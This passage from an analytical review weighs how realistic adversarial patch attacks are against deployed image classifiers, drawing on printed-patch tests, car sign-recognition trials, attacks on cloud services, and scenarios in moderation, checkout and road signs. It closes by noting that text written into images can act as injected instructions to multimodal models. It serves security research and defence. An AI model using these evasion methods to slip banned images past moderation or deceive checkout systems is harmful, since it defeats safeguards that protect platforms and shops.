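*Unadversarial Examples* (2020) used the same kind of optimization to make patches that help a classifier instead of fooling it. The researchers printed the patches on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to household objects and photographed the objects with a phone. A ResNet-18 recognized a toy racing car in 22% of poses without its patch and 83% with it. The gains were smaller for an eggnog container (22% to 44%) and a coffee pot (39% to 56%). Helping a classifier is easier than fooling it, because the object itself already provides evidence for the right class. But the patches still worked when printed, without any extra training for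 printing, and the gains varied enough between objects that a result from only one could be misleading.

### Angle and distance in real photographs

The most detailed recent measurements come from Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including a laptop, a book and a stop sign, and photographed each from about 305 positions. The classifier, a vision transformer whose weights they had used to make the patches, returned the target class for 45.3% of the photographs.

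Yuan and Zhang also built a 3D model of each scene from photographs without the patch. They rendered it from the same camera positions and pasted the patch on top as a flat image, adjusted for the viewpoint. These are the target success rates:

| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch, photographed | Flat patch, pasted onto a rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% |
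| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% |

The success rate for patches that roughly faced the camera fell from about 61% to 25% beyond 3 metres, as we would expect when a patch covers less of the picture.

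The effect of angle is less clear. Within a metre, the patches almost never worked beyond 45 degrees. This roughly matches the cutoff near 60 degrees that Lennon and colleagues found in a simulation that didn't model lighting or colour changes. But between 1 and 3 metres, the steepest angles gave the highest success rate in the table. Yuan and Zhang don't explain this. One possible explanation is that the photographs in the two rows show different objects, each of which had its own patch. The 0.2% is therefore weak evidence for a general limit at 45 degrees.

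The table also shows how misleading pasted patches can be. Their overall success rate was 51.7%, only 6.5 points above that of the photographed patches, but at close range and steep angles the two rates differed by 60 points. Yuan and Zhang think the pasted patch keeps too much of its front-facing appearance.

In further tests with 3D models, patches trained without EOT rarely worked away from the original viewpoint. Training with changes in angle, position and size produced most of the improvement, while training only with blur and noise, or only with camera effects, produced almost none. Changing the weight of the non-printability score made no consistent difference. But these tests varied the camera's position and did not print the patches, so they were unlikely to show a benefit from printable colours.

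Yuan and Zhang fitted each patch to one view of one object, so their patches were not universal. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) also tests printed patches on a classifier, but only on traffic signs. Other recent printed tests used detectors. For example, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, and *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports results that were erratic even under a fixed test procedure. Few printed tests from 2025 and 2026 used classifiers, and none of those measured how often one universal patch, like the toaster sticker, works across many real scenes.

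## Whether patches are a realistic threat to deployed systems

Researchers broadly agree that patches fool classifiers in experiments, but they disagree about whether anyone would use one against a deployed system and whether it would work.

### The case for a real threat

An attacker can put a universal patch anywhere the camera can see it, without knowing what else will be in the scene. Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *TPatch*, stress the importance of this on open roads, where nobody can predict which cars and people will be in view. A patch fitted to one photograph is of little use there.

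An attacker doesn't need much skill. Brown and colleagues pointed out that someone could post a finished patch online for others to print, so those others wouldn't have to run the optimization themselves. Guesmi and colleagues consider physical attacks in general a more realistic danger than digital ones, because the attacker only needs to control objects in front of the camera, not the sensor or the software.

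Visibility is one of the main drawbacks of patches, but it matters only if somebody looks. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that people could not distinguish from the original picture, and found no compelling example. They meant this as a criticism of research on faint perturbations, but it also suggests that being visible is less of a drawback for patches.

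### The case against

Gilmer and colleagues make one of the main sceptical arguments. They ask whether a motivated attacker would choose an adversarial example over an attack that involves no machine learning. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over works in any light and from any angle, and takes no expertise. Signs also blow over in storms, so designers already have to build cars that can cope with a missing sign, which would also limit the damage from a patch.

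A sticker that affects only machines might stay up for weeks, whereas human drivers notice a missing sign and a road crew replaces it. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may last longer. But an ordinary patch affects every passing car that is vulnerable to it, so, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a pilot car with a patch detector could find it. Their patch works only when the attacker also aims sound at the target car's motion sensors, which blurs the camera's picture. This leaves other cars unaffected, but the attack loses the simplicity that made patches attractive.

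Another objection is that attackers seldom have the model. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, describe most commercial systems as closed, so users can't inspect the code or the components. Some are also "invisible", because an outsider may not learn whether, when or why the system reacted. An attacker then has no gradients or labels to learn from. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions. The lack of access matters a great deal for patches because they rarely produce their target class on networks they were not fitted to.

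Attackers don't need gradients if they at least receive labels, as HARDBEAT demonstrated. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a similar attacker, who tries random changes and keeps the best one at each step. Such attacks are possible against closed systems that answer queries, but attackers who can't see a system's outputs would have to rely on a patch that transfers from another model.

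A deployed system also contains more than one classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's defence against spam. The first looks for signs of automation, such as scripts that send many requests. The second checks whether the account obtained its permission to post legitimately, and the third checks whether the account behaves like a normal user's. The last layer consists of classifiers that examine the content, such as nudity detectors. A blocked user typically can't tell which layer stopped the post, and the system may respond differently to the same post at different times.

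The first three layers mainly target automated or large-scale abuse. Apruzzese and colleagues report that most violations that reach the last layer are small in scale and come from real users. Someone who posts a single banned picture from an ordinary account may therefore face little besides the content classifiers, which are what a patch attacks. The layered design is a much stronger reason to doubt the threat from patches in spam campaigns than in single posts.

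Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks "with no obvious watermarks", rather than optimizing an adversarial example. A universal patch is an obvious watermark, because every copy has the same pattern. If attackers share it online, defenders can download it too and train a detector on it. Kumar and Agarwal's best detectors were almost always right about a patch they had been trained on. Sharing a patch saves other attackers from having to optimize their own, but it probably also shortens the time for which the patch works. Attackers could keep replacing it, since those detectors did much worse on unfamiliar patches, but somebody would have to repeat the optimization each time.

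Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real applications may not immediately need models that resist adversarial attacks, because other design choices could reduce the risk at lower cost. This argument is more convincing while certified defences remain slow or leave many images without a guarantee. It is less useful for applications that do need protection.

### The search for real incidents

If patches were already a practical weapon, there should be some record of their use. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides for a 2023 talk, they said they had found no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, so their search produced no documented attack with a universal patch.

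This keyword search is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. It would miss a report that describes a strange sticker in ordinary words, and it is now more than four years old. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about attacks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues combined earlier reports with newly collected ones in *When Your AI Becomes a Target* and still reached only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. They complain that published reports omit crucial information about the company and its system.

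Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers, for example to recognize logos. In July 2022 it was uncertain about 9,174 pages among the most imitated websites. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples, and then studied those in detail. The attackers had used methods that don't require a gradient. They had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20, and stretched the logo or left it out on others.

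The study shows that criminals do try to evade image classifiers and that simple tricks sometimes work. It was less suited to finding optimized attacks, because the sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about and would have missed any adversarial example that made the detector confidently return "harmless". The researchers also acknowledge that they can't prove how an attacker made a given page, and they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their slides about whether real attackers compute gradients.

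Grosse, Bieringer and other colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners in *Why do so?* and found evidence that people circumvent AI systems in practice. *Position* (2024), a proposal for how to report AI security incidents, gives bypassed malware detectors as one example. So attackers with a motive exist, but neither paper documents one who chose a universal patch.

### Four cars and thirty attacks

Tests on commercial products can show whether patches would work if attackers used them. The largest such test on cars targeted object detectors, not classifiers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models that recognize traffic signs. They reproduced three published attacks whose stickers are meant to hide a sign from the car, including Eykholt and colleagues'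 road-sign attack.

The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they optimized the stickers on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. The stickers were not universal and were designed for either stop signs or 25 mph speed limit signs. Two of the cars recognize stop signs and three recognize speed limits, which makes five pairings of car and sign. Combining each pairing with three attacks and two detectors gave 30 combinations. The team drove each car past each altered sign three times, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

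| Car | Sign | Combinations that hid the sign | Car stores detected signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | stop | 0 of 6 | no |
| C2 | stop | 2 of 6 | yes |
| C2 | speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C3 | speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C4 | speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |

Two combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. However, one product, C2, had a serious weakness. An attacker who knew which sticker worked on it could have reliably hidden stop signs from it, at least under these conditions. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to the manufacturer.

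The last column of the table is their main explanation for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. In such a car, a single moment of correct detection is enough to defeat a hiding attack. Suppose the approach to a sign has m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a detection, and that an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability x, independently of the others. The chance of hiding a real sign all the way is

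xᵐ

while the chance of making the car store a false sign at least once is

1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

Suppose each of two patches has a 50% chance of fooling a sign detector in any one frame, independently of the other frames, and the system checks five frames. If the system reacts to a single detection, a patch that hides a real sign must work in all five frames, so it succeeds about 3% of the time. A patch that creates a false sign needs to work in only one, so it succeeds about 97% of the time.

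Wang and colleagues applied this correction to printed stop-sign attacks on the detectors the attacks were designed for. The success rate fell from 57% to 6.6% for Eykholt and colleagues' attack, from 87% to 45% for a second attack and from 48% to 5.2% for a third. On six other public networks, the average fell from 39% to about 13%, close to the 6.67% on real cars. These drops may be somewhat too large, because the formula treats the stretches as independent, while a sticker that works in one stretch is probably more likely to work in the next.

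Storing signs can't be the whole reason the attacks failed, because all six attacks on C1 failed even though it doesn't store them. The only two successes were on a car that does store signs. Poor transfer from public detectors to the cars' own networks would explain the failures on C1, and probably many of the others.

The test conditions also made the attacks less likely to succeed. The cars drove at 5 mph, the limit in the car park, so their cameras had far more chances to detect each sign than at normal speed. Three runs are too few to reliably estimate the success rate of any single combination. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs about 6% of the time. The cars' manufacturers account for about a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but that share includes a fifth brand that the team did not test, and other models from the same brands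 may use different software.

Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars, but their formula suggests that creating a false sign would be easier than hiding a real one. A universal patch that produces a chosen class is more like creating a sign than hiding one. For one published method, the corrected success rate on other networks was 64% for creating a stop sign and 12% for hiding one. However, an attacker could also make a car detect a stop sign by holding up a real one.

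An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), had results more favorable to attackers. It reports that printed speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign classification in real driving conditions, even though the attackers had no access to its model. The test used only one car, so it can't show how common the weakness is, and C2 shows how much cars differ.

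### Two cloud services and a set of edge patches

HARDBEAT's success on Microsoft Azure and Clarifai looks like stronger evidence about commercial classifiers. Its success rates ranged from 57% to 90% on Azure and from 54% to 93% on Clarifai. Tao and colleagues needed only 240 queries per patch, so a limit on queries might not have stopped them.

These results cover ten of the 90 combinations of original and target digit on each service. On Clarifai, seven of the ten had "4" as the target and the other three had "3". When Tao and colleagues attacked their own ResNet-18 on the same kind of digits, with about 200 times as many queries, only 34 of the 90 combinations exceeded a 50% success rate. All 20 combinations tested on the services exceeded it, so they were probably among the easier ones.

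The researchers had trained both classifiers themselves, so the test shows only that these companies' training tools can produce vulnerable classifiers and that their interfaces let an attack through. It doesn't show that anyone could fool a product built on such a classifier, because the product might add other checks or never reveal the label.

*The Outline of Deception*, from December 2025, describes edge patches designed to be less noticeable on traffic signs. A segmentation model finds the outline of the sign, and a generator network fills a thin ring along it with colours and textures similar to the surroundings. The ring covers less than 10% of the picture on average and leaves the number or symbol visible. Each patch is made for one picture, so it is not universal. An attack counts as a success if the classifier outputs any wrong class.

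Digitally applied patches reached peak success rates of 80% to 92% against four classifiers of Chinese traffic signs. For the physical test, the researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and cropped the photographs before classifying them. The network used to make the patches misclassified 78.3% of the photographs, and three others misclassified 43% to 52%.

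The transfer rates are higher than those for universal patches, but the researchers chose samples that had already transferred well in the digital test. The distances are also far shorter than those at which a car has to read a sign, and success fell as the distance grew. Cropping by hand skips the step in which a car's software finds the sign. None of the four networks was a commercial system.

The tests differ so much that their success rates are hard to compare:

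| Test | System attacked | Kind of model | Universal patch? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | four car models | closed; stickers made on detectors | no, one type of sign | 2 of 30 combinations worked |
| *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | a commercial car | sign classification | no, speed limit signs | consistent success |
| Tao and colleagues | two cloud services | classifiers trained for the test | only within one original class | 74% target success |
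| *The Outline of Deception* | no commercial system | four classifiers | no, one picture | 43% to 78% any wrong class, printed |
| *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* | Taobao and JD | product recognition | yes | accuracy fell to about 55% |

Only the last test tried a printed universal patch on services that the public was using, so it is the best evidence here that such a patch can affect a deployed system. However, its photographs did not control for the sticker hiding part of the product. The toaster sticker also affected a phone app, but only when it filled much more of the picture than it did in the banana photograph.

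### A banned picture

Content moderation is probably where patches favour an attacker most. Someone who wants to post a banned picture only needs the classifier to give it a harmless label, and any such label will do. The attacker controls the file, so printing, lighting and distance don't matter. In a square picture 1,080 pixels wide, a square patch covering 2% of the area is about 153 pixels wide and hides little of the content. A thin frame would hide even less. People who want to see the picture won't mind the patch, and neither will someone who posts it to harass others.

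Someone trying to get an image past a moderation model has easier options than a patch, such as cropping or blurring the image. Gilmer and colleagues note that people who illegally stream pay-per-view events already crop the video, add a large background or film a television screen. These methods require no knowledge of the model, and a user can try several in a few minutes. A universal patch would be better only if it worked much more reliably, and it probably wouldn't without access to the moderation model.

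If a platform's model leaked, or if the platform used one with public weights, patches could quickly become a greater threat. One person could compute a patch and thousands could paste it onto their pictures, at least until the platform began detecting it.

### A cheap label at the checkout

In a shop that uses a camera to identify fruit and vegetables, a shopper might use a patch to pay for onions while taking home avocados. The patch would have to make the classifier output a particular cheap item, which is harder than causing any error, but its size would be manageable. A camera 50 cm above the counter with a 60 degree field of view covers an area about 58 cm wide, so a patch filling 5% of the picture would be 13 cm wide. If the software crops the picture to the item, a smaller patch would be enough.

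A checkout's fixed camera removes much of the variation in angle, distance and lighting that weakens printed patches. The screen shows the predicted label, which is the only feedback the HARDBEAT attack requires. But 240 attempts at a checkout would attract attention, so the attacker would need the same system at home or a patch that transfers from another model.

A dishonest shopper could more easily choose the wrong item on the screen or leave the avocados in the bag. The gain per visit is small, and a 13 cm square of bright colours would look suspicious to a shop assistant. Using the patch makes sense only if the shop has removed the easier options and nobody watches the counter.

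### A sticker on a stop sign

It is easier to cover a road sign with a bag, replace it or knock it over than to make an adversarial patch for it. An attacker might still prefer a sticker to affect automated cars without alerting human drivers. A 24 cm sticker may be large enough if the car's software crops the picture to the sign, but otherwise the sticker might have to be several metres wide.

A universal patch is designed to work in scenes the attacker hasn't seen, which adds little when the target is a road sign. The sign stays in one place and its design is public, so the attacker can photograph it and fit a sticker to it, as Eykholt and colleagues did. The attacker still lacks access to the car's classifier, and a patch that works across scenes doesn't solve that problem.

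Of the three uses, attacks on road signs have the most serious consequences and have been tested the most, but they depend least on the patch being universal. Attacks on content moderation depend on universality much more, and the commercial tests described here don't cover them.

### What multimodal models change

Many products now send pictures to multimodal models, which process images and text together. The SCAM benchmark showed that words written in an image can mislead these models, and *QuISE* (2026) points out that such words can also act as instructions. An attacker may therefore not need to optimize a patch.

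Written words can act as universal patches, which weakens the argument that attackers seldom have access to the model, because writing a word requires no gradients or queries. It also supports the sceptics' prediction that real attackers will prefer simple methods. For example, an attacker could write a harmless description across a banned picture, or put a handwritten note that reads "onions" on an item at a checkout.

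Many larger models process images with CLIP, whose weights anyone can download, so an attacker could optimize a patch against a public component of a closed product. How often the patch would still work in the complete product is uncertain. *Attacks on multimodal models* (2024) reports high success rates, but only for the models used to train the patches.

Defenders also have new options, such as Liu and colleagues' method for making CLIP less sensitive to written words. An operator could ask a multimodal model whether a picture contains a suspicious sticker, although a patch or written instruction might influence that answer too.

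The tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure how written words affect models and don't measure how often a printed universal patch changes a finished product's decision. A shop or platform could start by testing a handwritten label and an optimized patch of the same size on the same pictures. If the label works as well, an attacker has little reason to compute the patch.
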